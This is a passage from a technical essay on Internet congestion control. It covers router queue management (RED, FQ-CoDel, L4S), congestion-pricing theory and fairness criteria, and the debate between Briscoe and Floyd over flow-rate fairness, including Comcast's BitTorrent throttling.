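Random Early Detection (RED), which Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson published in 1993, requires much less work from the router because it keeps a single queue. The router tracks the average queue length. It accepts every packet while the average is below a lower threshold, and above that it drops arriving packets at random, with a probability that rises with the average. The drops signal senders to slow down before the queue is full. Rules of this kind are called active queue management (AQM).

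RED does little about an unresponsive flow, one that keeps its rate up when it loses packets. If the router drops 4% of all packets, an unresponsive flow sending 10 megabits per second still delivers 9.6, while the TCP-friendly limit on a 100-millisecond path is only 0.73 megabits per second. The unresponsive flow loses more packets than a TCP-friendly one only because it sends more.

### Floyd and Fall's proposal

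Floyd and Fall wanted routers to add a penalty for traffic that did not slow down in response to congestion. They thought relying on prices alone was risky, because providers would have to add capacity and introduce workable charges faster than this unresponsive traffic grew. They also doubted that fair queuing was enough.

When Floyd and Fall gave each flow its own queue in the earlier simulation of three TCP flows and one UDP flow, the router held the UDP flow to about a quarter of the shared link, and total goodput barely fell. They then ran one TCP flow against three UDP flows. At high load, goodput fell to 10% of normal with a first-in, first-out queue and to 35% with separate queues. The separate queues protected the TCP flow's quarter of the link, but the UDP flows filled the other three quarters with packets that their slow last link could not deliver. Goodput fell under both kinds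 of queue as the proportion of UDP flows increased.

*The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, by McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, gives a smaller example. Two flows each send 20 units into a link that carries 20, so a fair router lets through 10 of each. One flow then reaches a link that carries only 2, and loses 8. If it had sent 2 from the start, the other flow could have had 18 instead of 10. In the paper's simulations, senders that adjusted their rates purely for their own benefit removed much of this waste. The result assumes that all routers enforce fair shares and that senders code their data so that the receiver can use whatever packets arrive.

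Floyd and Fall also objected that fair queuing encourages a sender to keep its queue from emptying, so that it never misses a turn, and that fair queuing spreads out short bursts that an ordinary queue would pass on together. They proposed keeping the single queue and having the router restrict selected heavy flows during congestion. RED makes these flows easy to find because the flows that send the most also have the most packets dropped.

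A heavy flow could fail any of three tests. One checks whether it exceeds the TCP-friendly rate for the current loss rate. The router does not know the flow's round-trip time, so it uses twice the one-way delay of its own outgoing link. This is the shortest the round-trip time could be, so the test errs in the flow's favor. The test works well on links with long delays, such as satellite links, but catches few offenders on links with short delays.

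A router can test whether a flow is unresponsive without knowing its round-trip time. A TCP flow should at least halve its rate when losses quadruple, so the router restricts a flow if losses have risen more than fourfold and the flow still sends at 90% or more of its earlier rate. It lifts the restriction only after the flow's rate has fallen to half of what it was when the restriction began. The test cannot detect unresponsive flows when losses are steady, but a router could deliberately drop more of one flow's packets and measure how its rate changes.

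The last test is for disproportionate use, and even a flow that follows TCP's rules can fail it. Let n be the number of flows that have recently lost packets. A flow fails if its share of the traffic exceeds

ln(3n)/n

and its rate is also high for the current level of congestion, above 12,000/√loss bytes per second. With 10 flows, the limit on a flow's share is 34%, and with 100 flows it is 5.7%. At a loss rate of 1%, the rate limit is about 1 megabit per second. When losses are rare the limit is higher, so the router tolerates more inequality when there is less competition for the link.

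All three tests depend on what the router counts as a flow. Floyd and Fall counted each connection separately, which lets a program gain an advantage by opening several in parallel. With ten connections, a single loss cuts the program's total rate by 5% instead of 50%. A router can prevent this by treating all traffic between two addresses as one flow, but encryption can hide the details it needs to tell flows apart. Floyd and Fall had not yet worked out an implementation, and they thought having some such mechanism in routers mattered more than its exact design.

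### CHOKe and FQ-CoDel

CHOKe, a 2000 variant of RED, penalises heavy flows without keeping any record of them. When the average queue is above RED's lower threshold, the router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue. If both belong to the same flow, the router drops both. Otherwise it applies RED's normal rule to the new packet. A flow that fills 60% of the queue therefore loses about 60% of its arriving packets in this way, and each match also removes one of its waiting packets. A flow that fills 2% of the queue loses about 2% of its arriving packets. The penalty weakens when many unresponsive flows share the queue, because each holds only a small part of it.

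FQ-CoDel returns to separate queues, with little enough overhead to run on a home router. *The Flow Queue CoDel Packet Scheduler and Active Queue Management Algorithm* (Hoeiland-Joergensen, McKenney and colleagues, 2018) describes the Linux version. The scheduler assigns each packet to one of 1,024 queues based on its addresses, port numbers and protocol, in a way that outsiders cannot predict. With 100 active flows, each has about a 91% chance of having its own queue. Each queue needs less than 64 bytes of bookkeeping.

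The router serves the queues in turn, about 1,500 bytes at a time. Flows that have not built up a queue go first, which helps phone calls and other light traffic. Within each queue, an algorithm called CoDel measures how long packets wait. If the shortest wait stays above 5 milliseconds for 100 milliseconds, CoDel starts dropping packets from the front of the queue.

An unresponsive flow does not slow down after these drops, so its queue keeps growing, but the router still serves the other flows in turn. If the queues reach a total of 10,240 packets, the router discards up to 64 at once from the largest queue, which will normally be the unresponsive flow's.

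The definition of a flow causes trouble here too. An encrypted tunnel counts as one flow however many connections it carries, and a program with ten connections gets up to ten shares. Hoeiland-Joergensen and colleagues note that an Internet provider may care more about fairness between customers, and that an operator can reconfigure the queues to provide it. Enforcement can also undo voluntary restraint. Some background transfers try to take less than their fair share by slowing down when they detect rising delay. Hoeiland-Joergensen and colleagues found that because FQ-CoDel keeps the delay low, these transfers no longer get that signal and speed up to a full share.

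### L4S

L4S, short for Low Latency, Low Loss, Scalable Throughput, relies less on the router and more on the sender. It aims to keep queuing delay very low for uses such as video calls and games. As soon as a queue starts to form, the router marks packets instead of dropping them. L4S senders respond to each mark with a small cut, whereas Reno would halve its window. In a shared queue, these small cuts would let L4S flows crowd out standard TCP.

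The main design therefore has two queues, one for each kind of traffic, and links their congestion signals. When the router marks a fraction p of L4S packets, it drops or marks about (p/2)² of the other packets. An L4S flow then averages about 2/p packets per round trip, and a Reno flow averages 2.44/p according to the TCP-friendly formula. The two flows get similar rates if their round-trip times are similar. The router does not need a separate queue for each flow.

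This balance depends on senders labeling their packets honestly and responding to marks as the standard requires. A sender that labels its packets as L4S and then ignores the marks can take capacity from others unless the router has a separate safeguard. Critics also pointed to older routers that mark packets but have only one queue. These routers send both kinds of flow the same signal, so the L4S flow slows slightly while the standard flow halves its rate. A queue for every flow would prevent both problems, but supporters of the two-queue design wanted to avoid tracking each flow. Brown and colleagues object that L4S only separates two classes of traffic and dictates how senders in one of them must behave.

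The IETF published the L4S specifications in January 2023 and classed the main ones as Experimental. Two years later, the American cable company Comcast began introducing L4S to home customers in several cities.

### Recursive Congestion Shares

Brown and colleagues want a sender's bandwidth to be independent of its congestion control algorithm, as long as the algorithm avoids heavy, persistent loss. Fair queuing can achieve this, but they argue that equal shares per flow make no commercial sense, since customers pay for access to the network and not for flows. Their framework, Recursive Congestion Shares (RCS), rests on three principles:

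- Routers enforce shares only during congestion, and the shares are relative weights, with no guaranteed rates.
- The weights follow existing contracts, from the customer to the provider and from that provider to the next.
- The network decides how much capacity two endpoints get between them, and the endpoints decide which of their traffic uses it.

Suppose networks A and B, with weights of 2 and 1, feed a congested link with a capacity of 120 units. A's traffic gets 80 units and B's gets 40. If A has two customers with weights of 3 and 1, they get 60 and 20. The second customer can open a hundred connections or run a more aggressive algorithm, but it still gets 20 as long as the others use their full shares.

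Packets usually travel up from the sender through its providers and then down to the receiver. The sender's side sets the weights on the way up, and the receiver's side sets them on the way down. If the sender and receiver use the same provider, the receiver's weights apply. This stops a video company from paying a provider to favour its traffic on a customer's line.

Brown and colleagues tested RCS on emulated networks with senders that ran Reno, CUBIC or BBR. With first-in, first-out queues, some flows were starved and one got up to fifteen times more than its intended share. With RCS, flows stayed close to their intended shares whichever algorithms the senders used. Ordinary fair queuing also made the choice of algorithm matter much less, but the shares it gave did not match the contracts. In simulations based on real relationships between providers, no sender could gain by sending more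 aggressively.

RCS can also help before every network adopts it. On a path through four networks, one flow's bandwidth typically differed by 51% from what it would have been under full adoption. The difference fell to 17% when one of the four networks used RCS, and to 7% when all four did.

Cost is a bigger obstacle, because a complete version would need millions of queues, one for every party with a contract. One manufacturer told the researchers in confidence that it would soon sell routers with almost half a million queues. The researchers suggest that routers could track only the parties that exceed their shares, but they have not tested this at the scale of the Internet.

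Operators would configure the weights, so customers who pay more could get more bandwidth during congestion. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that weights strictly proportional to payment would raise serious questions about equity, and suggest that operators set a minimum and a maximum. They also concede that today's Internet works reasonably well without RCS.

### Where routers enforce shares today

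Enforcement by routers cannot explain why senders kept restraining themselves for the first decade, because in 1998 Floyd and Fall still found no concrete incentives for them to do so. It may explain more now, at least near the edges of the network. Linux has included FQ-CoDel since 2012, and by January 2018 it was the default in Fedora, Arch and OpenWrt, which runs on home routers. McCullough and colleagues report that many networks use fair queuing or similar methods, but in 2024 Brown and colleagues still treated first-in, first-out queues as the status quo.

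The two accounts are compatible if enforcement is common at some bottlenecks and rare at others. Providers also typically cap each customer's line at the contracted speed, but the cap does not protect other customers from congestion further inside the network.

A router with separate queues protects each flow's share of the link, but flows may still get unequal throughput because a flow's algorithm affects how much of its share it uses. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, tested Google's newest BBR algorithm against CUBIC on a commercial MikroTik router with a 10-megabit limit. With FQ-CoDel switched on, BBR still got significantly more throughput in both directions. One possible reason is that CUBIC backs off after CoDel's early drops and leaves part of its share unused, which the router gives to BBR.

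## The view that congestion signals work as prices

Routers influence senders even where they do not enforce shares, because senders react to lost, marked or delayed packets. In the late 1990s several researchers, including the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly, showed that these signals can work like prices in a market. Each sender reacts only to congestion on its own path, yet together they divide the network efficiently. According to *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study for the UK's research assessment, Kelly first considered the idea because Jacobson's 1988 work cited earlier papers by him and other mathematicians.

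### The allocation problem

Suppose source s sends at rate xₛ and gets a benefit, or utility, of Uₛ(xₛ). More bandwidth always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. This suits file transfers, which can run at any speed, better than phone calls, which fail below a certain rate. The problem is to

maximize Σ Uₛ(xₛ), subject to yₗ ≤ cₗ for every link l,

where yₗ is the total rate of the sources that use link l and cₗ is the link's capacity. A central planner would need to know everyone's utility and coordinate all the sources that share links, which is impractical on the Internet.

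For example, a network might have two links, each with a capacity of 1. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. Every unit of capacity given to the long flow takes a unit from each short flow.

### From capacity limits to prices

The standard method for such problems replaces each capacity limit with a price pₗ for using the link, called a Lagrange multiplier. Subtracting the cost of exceeding the limits from total utility gives

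L = Σ Uₛ(xₛ) − Σ pₗ(yₗ − cₗ).

A source's rate counts towards yₗ on every link it uses. Collecting the terms for each source therefore gives

L = Σ [Uₛ(xₛ) − qₛxₛ] + Σ pₗcₗ,

where qₛ is the sum of the prices along the source's path. Each bracket contains only one source's rate, so each source can solve its own part of the problem. It raises its rate until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

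U′ₛ(xₛ) = qₛ.

The source does not need to know who else is sending, or which link on its path is congested.

The prices still have to be right. In Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, each link finds its own price by comparing its load with its capacity:

new price = old price + γ(yₗ − cₗ), but never below zero.

Here γ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while demand exceeds capacity and falls while the link has spare capacity. It can settle only when the link is exactly full, or when the link has spare capacity and the price is zero.

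Suppose every flow in the two-link network has utility log x, so its best rate is 1/q. For the long flow, q is the sum of both links' prices, so when the two prices are equal, its best rate is half that of a short flow. The table starts both prices at 1 and uses γ = 0.5.

| Round | Price of each link | Short flow | Long flow | Demand on each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
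| 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The long flow gets one third of each link and the short flows get the remaining two thirds. This allocation maximizes total utility, but the adjustment must be small enough for the price to settle. With γ = 4, the price would alternate between 1 and 3 forever, and demand would alternate between 150% and 50% of capacity.

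Low and Lapsley argued that the method reaches the optimum on any network if the adjustments are small enough and any delays are bounded, even when sources and links act at different times on outdated information. Karbowski's *Errors in Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"* (2002) identified mistakes that left the proofs of both their theorems incomplete. His companion note, *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, proposes a repair for the second theorem, which covers the case with delays.

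Low and Lapsley also tested the method on two PCs, with three sources that started 40 seconds apart. The rates stayed close to the predicted optimum as sources came and went. When one source had twice the utility of the others, it got twice the bandwidth. But their links sent prices to the sources in special control packets, which Internet routers do not send.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, had reached the same kind of optimum with rules closer to AIMD. Kelly (2001), in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, restates their main model. Each user has a weight w and changes its rate according to

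dx/dt = κ(w − xq),

where κ sets the speed of adjustment and q is approximately the fraction of the user's packets that come back with a congestion signal. The rate grows steadily and shrinks in proportion to the stream of signals. It stops changing when x = w/q, so w is what the user would pay per second if q were a real price.

Kelly and his colleagues proved that these rates always converge to a single stable point. Their proof shows that one function of all the rates, total utility minus the network's congestion costs, keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. If users also choose their own weights to maximize utility minus payment, the system converges to the best allocation for their actual utilities. This result assumes that users ignore their own effect on the price. The basic model also assumes instant feedback. When signals are delayed, rates must adjust more gently to avoid oscillation.

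### What Reno implicitly maximizes

Jacobson and Karels did not derive Reno's rules from a utility function, but the TCP-friendly formula reveals one. With rates in packets per second, T for the round-trip time and p for the loss rate, the formula is x ≈ 1.22/(T√p). Solving it for the loss rate gives

p ≈ 1.5/(T²x²).

If loss is the price, a source that maximizes its net benefit sets U′(x) = p. Reno therefore behaves as if its utility were

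U(x) = −1.5/(T²x).

Key and Massoulié (2008), in *Control of communication networks*, give the same function without the constant. The utility is negative but still rises with the rate. Since 1/x is the time it takes to send one packet's worth of data, Reno roughly minimizes total transfer time, with more weight on flows that have short round trips. Halving the round-trip time quadruples the weight, which is why these flows get more bandwidth at the same loss rate.

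The function differs from the log x in Kelly's model because Reno reacts to congestion more strongly at high rates. A faster flow receives more loss signals, and each signal also causes a larger cut, since Reno reduces the rate by a fraction.

Steven Low's duality model of TCP, published in 2003, treats senders and routers as two halves of one calculation, in which senders adjust their rates and routers adjust the prices. Tang and Andrew explain in *Game Theory for Heterogeneous Flow Control* that the congestion signal only has to rise when a link is overloaded and fall when it has room. As long as it does, a router's exact rule for dropping packets has no effect on the final rates.

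Queuing delay can also be the price, and an ordinary queue produces it without special design. The queue grows at the rate y − c, and the wait equals the queue's length divided by c. The wait therefore changes at the rate (y − c)/c, which is Low and Lapsley's price rule with γ = 1/c. TCP Vegas, an algorithm from 1994, uses this signal. If a flow aims to keep N of its own packets waiting in queues, its rate times its queuing delay must equal N, so its rate is N divided by the price, as it would be with a utility of N log x.

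### The α-fair family

"Efficient" depends on which utilities the senders are maximizing. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, proposed a family of fairness goals that covers most of the usual choices:

U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α), or log x when α = 1.

With these utilities, a source facing the price q sends at the rate q^(−1/α). If its price doubles, its rate falls by half when α = 1, by about 29% when α = 2, and hardly at all when α is very large. In the two-link network, the long flow always faces twice the short flows' price, so its rate is lower than theirs by a factor that depends only on α.

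| Goal | α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Minimum potential delay | 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min fairness | ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The middle rows come from setting a derivative to zero. If the long flow gets x, each short flow gets 1 − x. Proportional fairness maximizes log x + 2 log(1 − x), which requires 1/x = 2/(1 − x), so x = 1/3. Minimum potential delay minimizes the sum of the transfer times, 1/x + 2/(1 − x), which requires (1 − x)/x = √2, so x = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41.

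The choice of fairness criterion matters more on longer paths. Virtamo's *Fairness* gives general formulas for a chain of links. With ten links and one short flow on each, the formulas give the long flow 0.09 of a link's capacity under proportional fairness, 0.24 under minimum potential delay and still 0.50 under max-min fairness.

Reno corresponds to α = 2 when all round-trip times are equal, but a flow that crosses more links often has a longer round trip. If the long flow's round-trip time is twice that of the short flows, its share under Reno falls from 0.41 to 0.26.

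Key and Massoulié offer a reason to maximize such utilities even if they do not describe what users want. Real transfers arrive at random and leave when they finish. If the network shares capacity to maximize these utilities at every moment, the number of unfinished transfers does not grow without limit at any load below the links' capacity. This result holds for single-path transfers, but it can fail when a sender treats each path as a separate user. In a triangle of three equal links, where every transfer ran one TCP connection on the direct path and another on the two-link detour, backlogs grew without limit once the load passed 71% of capacity. Senders that coordinated the two paths could use nearly all of the capacity.

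### A price that nobody pays

The theory explains how millions of computers can divide a network efficiently without a planner if they respond to congestion signals according to their utilities. Why they respond that way is a separate question, because Internet users pay no money for lost packets.

Suppose ten flows with the utility log x share a link with a capacity of 1. The price settles at 10 and each flow gets 0.1. If one sender behaves as if its utility were 2 log x, the price rises to 11, its flow gets 0.18 and the others get 0.09 each. If the price is only a signal, the sender gets 82% more bandwidth and pays nothing for it. If the price is a real charge, the sender's bill doubles from 1 to 2 while its true utility rises by only 0.6, so exaggerating leaves it worse off.

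Low and Lapsley recognized this distinction, writing that their prices might or might not be part of a user's bill, and that an actual charge would give sources an incentive to choose the socially best rates. Otherwise the prices are simply a control signal. Ganesh, Laevens and Steinberg (2006), in *Congestion pricing and non-cooperative games in communication networks*, likewise argue that users have no reason to reveal their requirements honestly unless charges reflect need. Packet loss does penalize the sender somewhat, but usually far less than the model's price would, because an unresponsive flow still delivers most of its packets.

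The theory also makes it hard to identify a cheat. MulTCP, a research protocol that Kelly analyses, lets a user choose a number m and then behaves much like m ordinary TCP connections. In the model, a user who chooses a larger m simply has a higher utility for bandwidth. That utility could reflect an urgent medical transfer or an impatient person downloading a film. Ordinary TCP does not account for such differences in need, since two programs with the same path and algorithm get the same implicit utility.

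Low and Lapsley showed that, under mild conditions, almost any division of a fully used network is optimal for some set of utilities. This weakens the claim that TCP maximizes the welfare of its users, because finding a function that Reno maximizes is only weak evidence that the result is good for people. The function is more useful for predicting how the rates will settle.

Key and Massoulié favoured the price framework but relied on a norm to explain why senders followed congestion signals. They attributed TCP's dominance more to "social pressure from peer groups and standards bodies" than to users' incentives. They offered this judgment in their conclusion and did not test it.

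### When flows react to different signals

The theory does not require all senders to run the same algorithm. Kelly showed that a network with two kinds of rate control still settles at a single point if both respond to the same congestion signals. But the signal has to reflect the full cost of congestion. In one of his models, the router marks an arriving packet if at least B packets are already waiting, and the fraction of marked packets understates the correct price by a factor of B + 1. If connections then choose the routes with the fewest marks, adding a fast new link can reduce everyone's throughput, an effect road planners know as Braess's paradox.

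The guarantee of a single outcome can also fail when some flows react to loss and others to delay. A link produces both signals, but the relation between them depends on the link's buffer and its rules for dropping packets, so the link no longer has one price for all flows.

Tang and Andrew showed that Reno alone can cause the problem. Loss determines its window, but its rate is the window divided by the round-trip time, which includes queuing delay. They considered two Reno flows with base round-trip times of 30 and 100 milliseconds on a link of 100 megabits per second. With a small buffer, the flow with the shorter round trip gets about 3.3 times as much bandwidth. With a very large buffer, queuing delay dominates both round trips and the rates become nearly equal. The router's settings therefore affect the final shares, contrary to the simple duality model.

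Their other example has three links in a row. The outer two each carry 100 megabits per second and have buffers of 1,000 packets, while the middle link is faster but has no buffer. Two flows cross all three links with a base round-trip time of 100 milliseconds. Two others, with a base of only 3 milliseconds, each cross the middle link and one outer link. When the middle link has between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the capacity of an outer one, Tang and Andrew found two possible equilibria:

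- If the outer links are full, their queues add about 120 milliseconds to the short flows' round trips. The short flows slow down so much that the middle link never fills.
- If the middle link is full, there is no queue to delay the short flows. They keep their speed advantage, and losses on the middle link hold the long flows back enough to leave the outer links with spare capacity.

The same senders, algorithms and links can produce two different divisions of capacity. Each state sustains itself, so which one the network settles in depends on its history, not on the utilities or capacities.

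Tang and Andrew replaced the single optimization with a game that has one player for each type of signal. They proved that an equilibrium always exists, but not that it is unique or that real routers can produce the signals the game requires.

L4S fixes the relation between its two congestion signals in advance, which keeps the two kinds of traffic roughly balanced at one link. This is a simpler case than Tang and Andrew's, where two equilibria arise from the way several links interact.

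## The dispute over what should be shared: flow rates or congestion costs

TCP-friendliness and many router schemes judge fairness by comparing how fast flows send. Bob Briscoe, a researcher at the telecommunications company BT and University College London, called the idea that equal flow rates are fair "unsubstantiated dogma" in *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007). He urged engineers to reject new papers and standards that claimed fairness on that basis. He wanted to share out the cost that each user's traffic imposes on others.

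### Flows are not people

Fairness normally concerns people, households or companies, but a flow is only a transfer between two programs. When flows get equal rates, a user can gain by opening several at once or keeping them open longer than others do. Briscoe compared equal flow rates to handing out food rations in boxes of equal size without limiting how many boxes each person collects. To show why time matters, he imagined a refugee camp where everyone in the queue gets an equal piece of each loaf. Someone who joins every queue gets more bread than people who join only once, so equal pieces do not make the overall division fair.

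Routers cannot easily close these loopholes by counting addresses instead of flows, because hundreds of customers may share one address. Senders can also carry parts of each other's traffic. If three pairs of computers do this, their three flows become nine at the shared bottleneck. A fourth pair with a single flow then gets a tenth of the link, while each of the others gets three tenths.

Equal rates don't produce equal benefits either. Briscoe suggested that the value of a bit might differ by ten orders of magnitude between a text message and a video. Since each user's benefit is private, he proposed holding users accountable only for the costs they cause. Once a provider has built a network, sending more data imposes a cost only when a link is congested and each user's traffic restricts everyone else's.

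### Congestion volume

Briscoe measured this cost as congestion volume. For a user who sends at a steady rate,

congestion volume = rate × congestion level × time,

where the congestion level is the fraction of traffic that routers drop or mark. A user's congestion volume is therefore simply the amount of that user's data that routers have dropped or marked. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450. The router has to drop 50 of the 500 kilobits that arrive each second, so the congestion level is 10%. Over half a second, the two users cause congestion volumes of 10 and 15 kilobits.

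The difference between users grows over a whole day. In the next example, a shared link has a congestion level of 1% for four busy hours and zero for the other twenty. Every flow runs at 2 megabits per second.

| User | Data sent | Congestion volume |
|---|---|---|
| Light user: one flow for one busy hour | 0.9 GB | 9 MB |
| All-day user: ten flows for 24 hours | 216 GB | 360 MB |
| Off-peak user: ten flows for the 20 quiet hours | 180 GB | 0 |

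Comparing flow rates would show no difference between these users, but the all-day user causes 40 times as much congestion as the light user because they run ten times as many flows during four times as many busy hours. A provider that measured only data volume would treat the off-peak user as almost as heavy as the all-day user, although the off-peak user doesn't slow anyone else's traffic.

Briscoe (2009) argued in *Freedom with Accountability for Causing Congestion in a Connectionless Internetwork* that if people were accountable for congestion, they would probably give short transfers more bandwidth than long ones. This need not delay the long transfers much. Suppose a 100-megabit transfer and a 1,000-megabit transfer start together on a link of 10 megabits per second.

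| How they share the link | Small transfer finishes | Large transfer finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Large transfer uses ten flows, small one uses one | 110 s | 110 s |
| Equal rates | 20 s | 110 s |
| Small transfer gets nine tenths | 11 s | 110 s |

The link needs 110 seconds to carry both transfers, however they share it. Opening ten flows for the large transfer therefore doesn't make it finish sooner in this case, but the small transfer takes more than five times as long as it would at equal rates.

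Briscoe put a monetary value on congestion volume using the cost of the capacity that would relieve it. In his example, a 10-gigabit interface card costs $1,000 and the price rises with the square root of capacity, so a 20-gigabit card costs about $1,400. The smaller card costs an average of $100 per gigabit, but one more gigabit adds only about $50. He thought it fair to divide this upgrade cost among customers according to the congestion each causes.

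He did not want to bill home users for congestion, as Kelly's price model seemed to require. A provider could keep its flat monthly fee and include an allowance of congestion volume. If the allowance were 45 megabytes a day, the light user in the example would need a fifth of it. The all-day user would run out after half an hour of the busy period, and the provider could then slow that user's traffic instead of billing for congestion.

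### How senders would declare congestion

A provider can enforce such an allowance only if it can see how much congestion its customers cause. Receivers report lost and marked packets to senders, but a sender's provider cannot reliably read those reports, especially if they are encrypted.

Briscoe's solution was re-feedback, in which the sender passes the report back into the network by marking the packets it sends next. He called his specific design re-ECN, after Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), the standard method by which routers mark packets instead of dropping them. The IETF developed the idea further as Congestion Exposure, or ConEx. Mathis and Briscoe (2015), in *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts, Abstract Mechanism, and Requirements*, describe how the parts fit together. Suppose that routers along a path mark 2 of every 100 packets:

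- The receiver reports the marks, and the sender puts its own ConEx marks on 2 of its next 100 packets. At the start of a flow, before any report has arrived, it marks some packets as credit for congestion it might cause.
- The sender's provider counts the packets with ConEx marks and subtracts them from the customer's allowance. Briscoe (2012), in *ConEx Concepts and Use Cases*, notes that this is as easy as counting data volume.
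- Near the receiver, an auditor checks that the sender has declared at least as much congestion as the routers signalled.

A sender that declares too much congestion uses up its own allowance. If it declares too little, by marking only one packet in 100, it saves some allowance but fails the audit, and the auditor delays or drops enough of its traffic to cancel the gain. Networks along the path can also use the marks to estimate the congestion still ahead. If a sender declares 2% and routers have marked 0.5% of its packets before they reach a border, about 1.5% is expected on the rest of the path. The network on the far side of the border could hold its neighbour responsible for that remaining congestion.

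This arrangement depends on the audit, which works best with ECN because the routers' marks stay on the packets until they reach the receiver. Dropped packets are harder to audit because an auditor often can't tell whether a missing packet was dropped or took another route. Mathis and Briscoe thought auditors could still count losses well enough on most home connections, where one known bottleneck causes nearly all of them. Some audit methods also have to track individual flows, although the allowance doesn't depend on individual flows.

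Neither re-ECN nor ConEx came into wide use. Providers gain little from reading marks that few senders supply, and senders have little reason to supply them until providers offer something in return, such as looser speed limits. ECN itself was a standard but still not widely deployed when Bauer, Clark and Lehr reviewed the field in *The Evolution of Internet Congestion* (2009). Floyd and Allman had expected such difficulties in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008). Re-ECN needed marking in routers, enforcement at both ends of a connection and new terms between providers, and nobody controls the whole Internet.

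### The case for flow-rate fairness

Floyd and Allman responded to Briscoe's attack but did not attempt a point-by-point rebuttal. They defended rough flow-rate fairness as an acceptable goal for ordinary traffic, without claiming it was the best one. TCP achieves it without special equipment in routers or complicated contracts. By 2008 this system had carried email, web pages and video for twenty years, and generally gave everyone some bandwidth while preventing collapse. They conceded that users could cheat, but knew of no reports of frequent collapse or intolerable unfairness.

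Flow-rate fairness also needs very little information. A router can compare the flows in its own queue without knowing who sent them, what those users sent earlier or how congested the rest of the path is. A newcomer gets a share because existing flows back off, and needs no payment record or unused allowance. Sharing by congestion volume requires someone to track each user's congestion volume across every path and over time.

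Floyd and Allman disagreed with Briscoe about whether fairness should account for time spent online. They found it acceptable for someone online ten hours a day to get the same speed, at roughly the same price, as someone online for ten minutes. They also doubted that "you get what you pay for", Briscoe's summary of everyday fairness, had general support as a goal for the Internet. They warned that users with more money could starve users with less unless networks protect ordinary traffic.

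In *why fair sharing?*, the network engineer Vadim Antonov (2007) also objected that Internet providers maximise profit, so they want to serve their most profitable customers rather than divide costs fairly. Briscoe did allow for other policies, such as a university buying capacity at the market price and sharing it equally among its students. In *Transport Protocols Don't Do Fairness*, Briscoe (2008) argued that people can only settle fair sharing while the network is running, and that engineers had been wrong to try to settle it when they designed protocols.

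Both sides wanted senders to keep responding to congestion, but they disagreed about what should limit a user's total traffic. The Internet has worked for a long time, which supports Floyd and Allman's claim that rough fairness was good enough but does not show that it worked because of equal flow rates. Briscoe pointed out that some providers were already dissatisfied with the results. They had begun to inspect packets and throttle particular applications, and the developers of those applications were fighting back.

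### Comcast and BitTorrent

In the best-known example, users found in 2007 that Comcast was interrupting uploads by BitTorrent, a file-sharing program that exchanges pieces of a file over many connections. Comcast's equipment sent TCP reset packets, which tell a computer to close a connection, and disguised them as packets from the computer at the other end. A BitTorrent user could follow TCP's rules on every connection and still lose the upload.

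The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, ruled against Comcast in August 2008 by three votes to two. It found that the company had singled out particular applications and interfered with them even when the network was not congested. The FCC told Comcast to stop the practice by the end of the year and disclose what would replace it. Comcast complied but challenged the order, and a federal appeals court in Washington overturned it in April 2010. The court held that the FCC had not shown it had legal authority to regulate Comcast's network management. It did not decide whether interrupting BitTorrent was reasonable.

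By then Comcast had been running a different system across its whole network for more than a year. Bastian, Klieber and colleagues (2010), in *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System*, explain how it worked. About 275 cable modems shared each downstream port, the connection that carried data to a neighbourhood, and about 100 shared each upstream port. The system ignored applications and looked at each customer's total traffic:

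- If a port averaged more than 70% of its upstream capacity, or 80% of its downstream capacity, for 15 minutes, the system looked for heavy users.
- Any customer who had averaged at least 70% of the speed they paid for over 15 minutes got lower priority in that direction.
- The customer returned to normal priority after averaging less than 50% for about 15 minutes.

Lower priority had no effect unless the port was full, in which case these customers' packets waited until the others had gone through. In Colorado Springs, the largest test market, the system lowered the priority of an average of 22 out of 6,016 customers a day in August 2008. Bastian and colleagues reported in 2010 that Comcast had not traced any complaints to the system.

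Comcast's new system resembled Briscoe's proposal in some ways. It measured traffic per customer instead of per flow, so opening more connections did not help, and it acted only when a port was busy. But it compared each customer's speed with their plan instead of measuring the congestion they caused. On a busy port, someone who used 8 of the 10 megabits per second they paid for would lose priority, while a neighbour who used 30 of 50 would keep it. The system also disregarded heavy use after about 15 minutes, so it could not add up the congestion a user caused over a month. However, Comcast could install it alone, without new marks in packets or changes to anyone's computer. The affair supports both Briscoe's view that flows are the wrong unit for a provider and Floyd and Allman's doubts about how easily anyone could deploy his full scheme.

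### What operators police

In 2009 Bauer and colleagues described controls that operators were adding on top of TCP. Some capped the volume of data a customer could send or receive, some gave heavy users or certain applications lower priority, and some limited the speed of file sharing. These controls often worked over periods of 15 minutes, a day or a month, whereas TCP reacts within a fraction of a second. They did not say which method was best, but they advised regulators against making flow-rate fairness a policy goal while engineers were still reconsidering it.

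Comcast later abandoned its 2008 system. One of the engineers who had documented it confirmed this to the IETF and asked for the document to be reclassified as Historic. The RFC Editor's *Moved to Historic* announced the change in September 2020.

Operators still mainly limit speed and data volume. Each line has a speed cap, and many mobile plans and some home plans also have a monthly data allowance, after which the provider slows the customer down or charges more. Customer contracts rarely limit congestion volume. Some mobile plans come closer by lowering heavy users' priority only where the network is busy, but they still define heavy use by gigabytes, including those used when nobody else needed the capacity.

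## The view that stability no longer depends on restraint

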